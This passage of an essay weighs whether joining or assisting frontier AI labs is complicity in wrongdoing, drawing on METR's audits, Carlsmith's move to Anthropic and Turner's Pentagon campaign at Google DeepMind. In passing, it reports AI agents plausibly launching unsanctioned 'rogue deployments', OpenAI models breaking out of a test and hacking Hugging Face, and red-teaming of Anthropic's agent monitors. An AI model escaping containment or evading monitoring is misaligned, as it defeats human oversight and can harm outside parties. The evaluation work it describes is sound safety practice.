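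The 2026 terms were better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before they answer. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR showed them the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. The report was more critical than a company seeking only a certificate would probably have wanted. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them very hard to shut down.

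METR also lists the concessions it made. Companies could remove or disguise their private information, and METR noted this in the report only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It was slow to dispute redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any company could also leave without announcement before approving the use of its information.

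Letting companies leave an assessment silently could badly mislead readers of the final report. Suppose ten companies join and three of them have serious problems. If two of those three leave quietly, the report covers eight companies, only one of which has a serious problem. Every sentence in the report is accurate, but it shows a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 30%. A simple remedy would be to publish the names of all the companies that start.

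METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of the frontier labs. But it accepts large amounts of free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research. So the companies can't cut its salaries, but they can make its work slower and more expensive. One reader of the risk report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as testing is voluntary. METR can test some models without anyone's permission, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025. But an outsider can't see how a company uses AI internally by testing a public model.

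In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment. OpenAI could redact private information, and METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's efforts to fix the problem. These limits do little harm if readers know about them, but they would do a great deal if OpenAI told legislators that outsiders had examined everything.

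Critics who think these companies should not be building such systems at all may still, with some reason, call METR's work a contribution. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic can now repair them and carry on with more confidence. But the work also provides the public with evidence that a company's own account would probably have left out, and METR chooses its questions to produce such evidence. METR's work would score low for contribution and zero for shared purpose on Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame.

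The researcher reviewing a lab's safety plan could copy METR's better terms. Before starting, she could ask for the right to publish her conclusions, to say what the lab withheld, and to announce it if she quits. If the lab refuses all three, she will have learned a lot about what it wants from her.

### Military money for alignment research

Taking money from a wrongdoer leaves him with less of it, so an objection to taking it has to be about what he gets in return. He may get respectability, as Epstein did from MIT, or the work he paid for.

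LessWrong users argued about whether to take part in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One objected on moral grounds and suggested giving AI firm moral principles instead, such as peace and lawful behaviour. Another replied that this put "clean hands" ahead of results, because if alignment researchers refused all work funded by the Department of War, the department would still build AI systems, with fewer and worse safeguards. This user added that the department has the budget and a strong reason to solve alignment, because it can't deploy systems that pursue hidden goals or behave unpredictably. They also dismissed the suggestion about moral principles as a wish, since nobody can make a system good by writing "be good" in its training objective.

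The last point is fair, though a person can turn down a grant without having a rival research programme. The main argument assumes that the department's engineers are replaceable, so the weapons will be built whoever refuses, and that the alignment researcher is not, so her refusal would make a difference. Both assumptions could be true, since few people work on alignment and many build software. But a researcher would have to check whether the second holds in her own case. If an equally good applicant is next on DARPA's list, the project loses little when she declines. If she would do the same research with a foundation's money and publish it, the department can read it for free.

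The reply also undermines itself, because it assumes both that the department would use unreliable systems and that it couldn't. If the department can't deploy unpredictable systems, research that makes them predictable will lead it to deploy more of them. Suppose it would deploy 10 systems without the research, each with a 2% chance of a disastrous failure, and 40 with it, each with a 1% chance. The research would then raise the expected number of disasters from 0.2 to 0.4, even though each system would be safer. If the department would have deployed all 40 anyway, the research would cut the expected number from 0.8 to 0.4, and the reply would be right. The case for taking the money therefore depends on whether the department would deploy unreliable systems.

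Even reliable systems do harm when their owners use them badly. The reply addresses only whether the research lowers the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI. A person who objects to a particular war may be more concerned about a drone that does exactly what its operator wants. Making the drone more reliable would not remove her reason to refuse. Calling that reason a wish for clean hands doesn't answer it, just as calling George squeamish didn't answer his objection to making poison gas.

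The terms of the grant can narrow the disagreement. DARPA funds both openly published basic research and work on particular weapons. A researcher who takes its money to study why models deceive their users, and who may publish everything, gives the Defense Department little that hospitals and the department's critics don't also get. But a researcher who agrees to make a particular targeting system follow orders, and to keep the results secret, is helping to carry out the department's plan.

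## Is working at a frontier AI lab collaboration with wrongdoing?

If helping a frontier AI lab from outside can sometimes be collaboration with wrongdoing, working there looks like a much clearer case. An employee does what her manager asks all year and usually owns shares in the company, whereas an outside evaluator can publish her findings and leave. But the employee shares in a wrong only if the lab commits one, and critics accuse the labs of several different wrongs.

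### Which wrong?

Some critics accuse the labs of exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of catastrophe that hardly anyone has agreed to. Others object to the race, in which each company's progress pushes its rivals to hurry. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (Antonin 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Critics also object to military use. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company.

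An employee can contribute to one of these wrongs and not to another. Someone who studies how models deceive their users may lower the risk of catastrophe but also speed up the race by improving the product. A salesperson who wins a defence contract contributes to military use, but may do little to bring superhuman AI closer. An accuser therefore has to say which wrong they mean before anyone can judge how much the employee contributes to it.

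Some people deny that frontier labs are doing anything wrong. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, is a well-known sceptic about AI safety. If the sceptics are right about the danger, a lab is an ordinary technology company, and the accusation that it is gambling with everyone's lives fails.

The labs' leaders mostly accept that the danger is real but argue that they should build the technology anyway. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* (2026) gives three reasons for this view. The first is that the benefits outweigh the risk. Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, but he also promises a world without poverty or disease. The second is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. The third is that a less responsible rival would otherwise build it first.

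The argument from benefits faces an objection about consent. A surgeon may offer a dying patient an operation that has a 10% chance of killing him, but the patient decides whether to have it. The labs have never asked the billions of people who would share the risk whether they accept it. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks this is probably true even if we consider only the interests of people alive today, because they would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn more about safety.

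The need to study dangerous systems is a reason to build some of them, but it doesn't explain why several companies should build them as fast as they can. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway. This is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to a company. The argument is weaker if the company's entry makes its rivals go faster.

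A lab that does more good than harm may still wrong somebody. A drug company that saves a million lives wrongs the volunteers it misleads in its trials. The accusation fails at its first premise only if the good a lab does justifies how it treats the people it puts at risk.

### The case against taking a job

One critic tells every software engineer who asks about joining a lab not to. The critic argues that a lab mainly produces research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines closer, and thinks no lab is on track to make such machines safe. An applicant may reply that she will do only safety research, but the critic argues that most of the labs' safety work helps them keep building stronger models, or gives them an excuse to, and leaves the hard problems unsolved.

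Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, describes how safety research might help AI companies. A technique for inspecting a model can also show engineers how to improve it, and a model that does what people want is easier to sell. A researcher who reports that a model has a dangerous ability may inspire somebody else to develop it further. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

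Jobs can change after people accept them. Ellen warns that managers can tell a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for, and that she must then comply or lose her job. The example given is a second-hand rumour about Google DeepMind, which Ellen admits is unconfirmed. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised 2024) has slightly better evidence. The charity has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. An employee can refuse a reassignment, but small changes are harder to refuse than large ones, as in the case of Grisez's secretary, who began by correcting the grammar of her employer's lies.

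A researcher who keeps her role may have less influence than she hoped. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes early-career AI researchers who worried that improving AI would require complicity. Senior colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, but some also warned them about becoming the "ethics person" whose technical skills nobody took seriously.

Holly Elmore thinks the work also corrupts people. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells anyone who joined a lab to influence it that the lab is influencing them. In 2016, though, she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT appeared, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win.

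Jason, a reader of her post, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. If two colleagues shift each other's opinions by the same small amount whenever they talk, a newcomer who talks to 200 people receives 200 nudges, while each of them receives only one from her.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another reader, replied that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people at the labs. Elmore offers no figures, and an employee who changes her mind may have learned something, but a large salary makes it hard for her to know whether that is the reason. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay after they think they should leave, partly because the labs' pay often rewards them for staying longer. Jason suggested that employees live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company and say publicly in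 advance what would make them quit. These steps wouldn't stop an employee's opinions from drifting, but they would make it easier for her to act on her doubts.

A philosopher can also make an AI company seem more trustworthy without saying anything false, if people assume that someone so thoughtful would never work for a reckless employer. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that Amanda Askell works at Anthropic, that Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin work at Google DeepMind, and that some critics accuse the industry of "ethics-washing". *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* compares philosophers with scientists whose research is funded by companies. If an AI company paid for a study that found chatbots harmless to teenagers, the finding might still be true, but readers would want disinterested researchers to confirm it.

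Elmore thinks the real harm is that lab jobs keep people quiet, including some who don't work at a lab but may have signed a confidentiality agreement, hope to be hired by one, or have friends there. Cotton-Barratt thinks that people seeking jobs in AI policy face more pressure of this kind. He adds that working at a lab can give people expertise and a bigger audience, and that a safety paper from Google DeepMind affected public debate much more than the same paper would have if an unaffiliated group had published it. Both could be right. A lab job might help one researcher be heard while many applicants keep their doubts to themselves, and nobody can measure how much those applicants would otherwise have written.

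Replaceability comes up here, as it did with George. A commenter under Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, less skilled and less concerned people will take them, and the companies will still use the work to look responsible. The commenter would even defend taking a capabilities job, arguing that a worried engineer is harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety.

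80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of the people they want.

Elmore takes a different view of replacements, expecting that almost nothing would change at the labs if everyone in the effective altruism movement left together. One reader asked why companies would pay so much for people who weren't helping. Another suggested that such employees may help the company build things that sell while failing to restrain it. An employee in that position contributes to the wrong, and her good intentions don't reduce it. But if her replacement would do just as well, her leaving won't slow the company. Elmore's case for quitting then depends on what people do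 afterwards, and she wants them to speak out and press for regulation.

### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith accepts many of the critics' premises and thinks Anthropic itself may help cause the disaster he fears. He joined the company to help design Claude's character and what Anthropic calls a constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave.

He raises an objection to this job. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Anyone can write "do not take over the world", but building a model that obeys is much harder. He gives the objection some weight, but replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following a badly written document, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He also expects such documents to matter in ways that nobody foresees, and he thinks his background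 suits him to the work.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm. It can study the most advanced models, publish what it learns, set an example for other companies, support regulation and give credible warnings of danger. He thinks these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race, and he feels worse about the present industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would severely damage its business.

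This judgement is compatible with his view that no company should impose such a risk. The judgement compares a world with Anthropic to one without it, while the view concerns what a company may do to people. If both are right, Anthropic improves a bad situation and still does something that nobody should be free to do. Carlsmith therefore can't use the company's good effects to show that there is no wrong for him to share in, and he doesn't try to. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now aiming at superintelligence would be allowed to continue.

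Carlsmith also denies that whether the company does harm settles whether he does harm by working there. By default, he says, an employee helps her institution go further in its current direction, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But her own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm.

Suppose a company does 100 units of net harm a year, and a typical employee makes it 0.1% more effective at everything it does, which adds 0.1 units of harm. If her safety project prevents the 0.5 units she expects, she does 0.4 units of net good. If she has overestimated the project tenfold, it prevents only 0.05 units, and she does more harm than good. The harm she adds is fairly predictable because it follows from the company's size and direction. The benefit is harder to predict because it depends on one project, which she may overrate because she wants the job.

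Carlsmith adds that such a job might be impermissible even if its results are good. It might violate a deontological constraint, or be wrong once other people's choices are taken into account. According to some decision theories, a person should treat her decision as a policy for everyone who reasons as she does, because they will probably decide the same way even if she never communicates with them.

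For example, suppose 100 safety-minded people are each thinking of joining a lab, and none of them knows about the others. Each person who joins does 1 unit of harm by strengthening the company. There are 20 useful safety projects, each worth 3 units of good, and anyone who joins after those are taken has nothing useful to do.

| How many join | Good done | Harm added | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
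| 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

Each person who imagines herself as the only newcomer expects to do 2 units of good. If they all reason this way and join, they do 40 units of harm in total. The group would do best if 20 people joined and the rest stayed out, which suggests a rule of joining only to do a useful project that nobody else is likely to do. Carlsmith's claim to be especially suited to his job would count in his favour under that rule.

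He doesn't work through the problem this way, but he reports a reasonably strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work where they do. Hubinger shares his fears. In remarks Antonin quotes, Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Intuitions about particular people are some evidence, but most of us find it hard to believe that colleagues we admire are doing something seriously wrong.

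Carlsmith uses the idea of correlated choices to answer the argument that, if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should stop because it would want every company to stop. He replies that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's. This may be true of companies but is less convincing for job applicants. People who fear AI and are considering a safety job at the same lab have often read the same essays and weighed the same arguments, so their decisions may well be correlated. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, and says he is mostly accepting the downside of increasing that share.

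Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the company's communications staff informally aware of what he is planning. He expects that confidential information, social pressure and lack of time may still limit what he says. If he can't write publicly as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

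These are better terms than many employees have had. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or even mention the promise. Anthropic also once had secret agreements against criticism. Carlsmith calls them bad and says the company has since dropped them. But the approval requirement covers the subject he will know most about. If he came to think that Anthropic's instructions for Claude were dangerous, he would need the company's permission to draw on his own work to explain why, unless he left or broke the agreement.

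He tries to limit what outsiders infer from his choice by listing his disagreements with the company. He worries more about losing control of AI than most people at Anthropic seem to, and thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also admits that taking the job is some endorsement, because he would feel less comfortable working for some of Anthropic's competitors. But very few people who hear that a respected philosopher has joined Anthropic will read his several-thousand-word essay to learn how far he agrees with it.

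### What his critics replied

Elmore replied on Twitter with one word, "Sellout". Until then, the interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding for what seemed an anguished decision. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay said that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and accused him of tying himself in knots. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently.

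The second reader seems right that there is no contradiction. An engineer can believe that nobody should have built a nuclear power station on an earthquake fault and still take a job maintaining its cooling pumps. But her argument works only if she would actually be working on the pumps. If she spent half her time making the reactor more powerful, or if the owner used her reputation to get permission for a second one, her objection to the first would be little excuse.

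The same critic objected more convincingly that Carlsmith ignored the option of working against the companies, and that he might have done more good as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator seeking an international treaty to restrain them all. Carlsmith does discuss restraining AI development in general. He supports it, but he thinks people should also work on making AI safe, and that a lab can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. His reason for taking the job is that it might be the best way for him to help, which depends on how it compares with the other jobs open to him. He doesn't explain how he made that comparison, so readers can't check it.

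Critics can also question how he imagines the world without Anthropic. He says himself that anyone imagining that world should ask what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be at OpenAI, and others in government or at non-profits. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* points out that several of them, including Amodei, helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. Their earlier work may have helped to create the race in which a careful competitor now looks necessary. This is a reason to be careful about crediting the company with easing a problem that its founders may have helped to cause, though it doesn't show that Anthropic does more harm than good today.

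Another reader asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith thinks such a time may come, and wishes he were more confident that the company would recognise it and act. He does not name any specific signs by which he would recognise it himself. A public list of such signs would have helped outsiders judge whether his standards had slipped after a few years at the company.

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which could lose much of their value if the company stopped for safety reasons. Carlsmith told a critic that he would accept the shares for now, despite the conflict of interest, and keep thinking about whether to give them up. He wanted money to donate, but also for his own security and his family. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says more generally in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that it is very convenient to conclude that one's most useful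 job is at a famous company that pays extremely well. That conclusion may still be correct, but it deserves closer scrutiny from someone who doesn't gain from it.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was not, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which used the same method, appeared later that year.

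This was a large gain in usefulness, but the small model didn't necessarily know more, since the method mostly makes a model's existing abilities easier to use. Still, useful products bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for stronger models. 80,000 Hours says that the method has arguably sped up the whole field. Nobody can say by how much, because companies that wanted to sell chatbots had good reason to look for something similar and might have found it a year or two later.

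The critic who advises engineers against lab jobs thinks that other kinds of safety work carry the same danger. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check the work of other AI systems, may depend on building systems as good as human researchers. Developers can turn tests for dangerous abilities into targets. Studying a model's inner workings could show engineers how to make it more efficient. Safety research could plausibly speed up AI development in these ways, but these examples don't establish how often it does.

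Defenders also rely on judgement. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but admits that experts disagree about which research does. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Todd accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but he finds equally fast progress without that research scarier. He adds that the answer changes if making AI safe is impossible. The research would then have no benefit to offset the lost time.

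Suppose the first superhuman system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra month of preparation would lower this by 0.1 percentage points. A new safety technique lowers the risk by 0.5 points but also makes the system arrive sooner. If the system arrives three months sooner, the lost time adds 0.3 points and the risk falls to 19.8%. If it arrives eight months sooner, the lost time adds 0.8 points and the risk rises to 20.3%. The technique reduces the overall risk only if it brings the system forward by less than five months.

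People who disagree about such research may disagree about how much a month of delay is worth. 80,000 Hours mentions that slowing progress now could make it faster later, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime and developers could then use it all at once. If a month of delay were therefore worth only 0.02 points, bringing the system forward by eight months would add only 0.16 points, and the technique would be well worth having.

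Doing the research elsewhere doesn't avoid the problem. Todd gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Labs can use whatever such groups publish. A researcher who works outside a lab still doesn't give it her name or her spare hours, and no manager there can move her to another project. But if a technique mainly makes AI more profitable, she should worry about inventing it at a university too.

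### Comparing the jobs

80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help the company succeed and bring transformative AI closer. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it win, but makes exceptions for jobs aimed directly at reducing the risk. The table lists its views alongside the two factors that matter most to Lepora and Goodin, what the work contributes to the alleged wrong and how far the employee shares the company's aim of building stronger AI quickly.

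| Job | Contribution to risk and racing | Sharing that aim | 80,000 Hours' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | The most direct | Built into the task | Avoid, unless you strongly trust the company |
| Fine-tuning and applications | Less direct, though good products attract investment | Common, because the product has to succeed | Speeds up AI less than larger models do |
| Safety research | Varies by project | She can want a slower pace | Can be among the best jobs for reducing risk |
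| Security | Protects the company's lead, but also keeps models from thieves | Not needed | Probably good even at an irresponsible company |
| Government policy | Depends on what the company asks for | Hard to avoid when speaking for it | Often useful, but with a conflict of interest |
| Sales, communications, general operations | Indirect, through the company's growth | Varies from salesperson to payroll clerk | Avoid, unless you strongly trust the company |

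The charity discloses its own connection to Anthropic in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. Ellen complained that the charity's job board listed jobs that helped labs grow commercially, and that applicants could click through to them without reading the charity's warnings. The charity removed one listing but defended the others, arguing that a job outside safety can still be the best career step for some people.

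One argument for taking a capabilities job is that a person can learn the trade there and do safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasons that around 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by only 1 in 6,000. That figure understates what a person can add at a frontier lab. If 150 people train a company's largest model, one more enlarges the team by 1 in 150. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, but it doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

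The policy row is the hardest to judge from a job title. A policy employee might persuade legislators to require safety tests, or not to regulate her employer. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal law that he says Anthropic was quietly circulating in 2026. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by convincing a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop American states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Its defenders could say that a government able to shut companies down easily might abuse the power. But if Wiblin is right about the draft's effect, whoever wrote those clauses may have contributed more to the danger than many of the engineers.

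Two colleagues at the same lab can differ in whether they share its purpose. One safety researcher may hope that her results delay a launch, while another may be delighted when his results let the company launch before its rivals. People can also move from the first attitude to the second without changing jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends outside the company, so that they don't hear only from people whose incomes depend on its success.

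For the researcher who thinks the lab endangers the public, these differences matter more than which company employs her. If she joins the team that trains stronger models, she can't call their strength a side effect, because producing it is her job. If the lab's wrong is recklessly building such models, she is helping to carry it out. On the safety team, she may be working against that wrong. Before accepting that job, she could ask what happened the last time the team found a problem. If the company held back the model until it had fixed the problem, her work might make the public safer. If it released the model on schedule and mentioned the safety team in the announcement, she would mostly be helping it look careful.

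## What have employees who objected been able to change from inside?

A safety researcher who joins a lab usually hopes to influence more than her own project, and expects to have some say in the decision if the company is about to do something reckless. The economist Albert Hirschman described her options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, so voice depends partly on the threat of exit. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most go first and the complaints stop.

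Hirschman also worried about critics who stay too long. Some of President Lyndon Johnson's officials doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, hearing them out and then carrying on with the war. The doubters felt they had done their duty, and the others felt they had considered both sides.

### Project Maven

The best-known success by employees who objected from inside a technology company came in 2018, over Project Maven, Google's contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that broke international norms. Later that year it dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion, a decision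 Turner attributes to the principles.

Other contractors took over Maven, so the protest changed what Google did more than what the Pentagon did. In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting its AI principles, Google removed their bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, helped write the announcement.

### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed at least two people. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He expected the company to ignore another petition, or even the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers, so he looked for a few people it could not easily replace. He also thought managers could break up a large group by offering some members huge bonuses to stay. If a plan needs ten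 people to hold out, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, all ten will hold out only about 11% of the time.

Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested that Turner email Hassabis and the chief executives of Google and Google Cloud, Sundar Pichai and Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

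Before they met, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its contract. Google was also negotiating with the Pentagon, and Turner feared it would accept the terms Anthropic was resisting. He heard about the ultimatum on 25 February at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He ran after Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, but Bengio's office later declined to make a statement. He then interrupted a conversation to appeal to Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

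Russell agreed to help. Onstage that day, he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote, but the poll never took place. Turner says the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, gave changing reasons, including that Anthropic had by then made its own statement.

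Turner was also organising inside Google. More than 125 colleagues put a heart on his message about the ultimatum, and he used their names to find people who might sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two, asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal without limits. The organisers thought a smaller request was more likely to succeed, so they left out a demand to protect foreigners from warrantless surveillance, a decision Turner now regrets.

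In March he persuaded several colleagues, including Dean, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. This may have been his most effective step. The New York Times reported that the signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already given up one military contract after a staff protest.

Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It would have barred using Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. Seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Google could overrule them, but its AI staff would learn of this from a yearly report. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seven seats and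 capped any delay at ten days.

At their lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead this board. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff did not reply.

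In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon anyway. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. Google also agreed to help adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat and left on 9 June without another job.

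### What the people he names have said

Turner tells readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. He doesn't reveal what Dean told him at lunch. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas. The spokesperson's statement is compatible with his account, since people can listen politely to a proposal and adopt none of it.

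Hassabis had already defended working with governments. After the 2025 change, he told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said Google's principles had always been to weigh benefits against harms. He also told his biographer that he had once sought binding guarantees from Google, but then decided it would be better to earn its trust and be "at the table" when safety questions came up.

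In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner asks what Hassabis's influence has achieved, since the Pentagon contract contains no binding limit. He grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But anyone who stays in order to have influence should be able to give an example of using it, at least once secrecy is no longer needed.

Turner's argument about Dean is weaker. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding term. But Pichai might have let Dean go, and the Pentagon might have rejected any limits. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his proposal, though Google could then have walked away from the deal.

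Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks anyone who signed should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer stand by it, or quit. Dean left in August, and Hindustan Times' *Google's 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years* reports that he was starting an AI company with Google as a founding investor. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, whatever the motive, but it put little pressure on Google because the contract was already months old and Dean left on good terms.

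The 2018 protest had several advantages over Turner's. Its 4,000 signatories were nearly 5% of the workforce at the time, whereas the 600 in Turner's were about 0.3% of the 195,000 employed in 2026. Just before Turner's protest, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, showing what it would do to a company that refused. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google as one of eight companies in the Pentagon's agreements, so the Pentagon had seven other suppliers.

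### What the resignations changed

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids. She objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon deal broke, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents a "net evil". The contract stayed in force. EconoTimes relays a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to, but people who share an objection may leave at about the same time without influencing one another.

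Two researchers at rival companies resigned in the same week in February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and she feared advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. In remarks quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, she said OpenAI seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

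Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, gave a less specific reason for leaving. He was proud of his work there but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He feared a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and wanted to write and study poetry. Neither company is known to have changed a policy because of these departures. Hitzig's objection at least gave OpenAI something definite to change, but it is hard to say what Anthropic could have done to satisfy Sharma.

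Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had by far the largest audience. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

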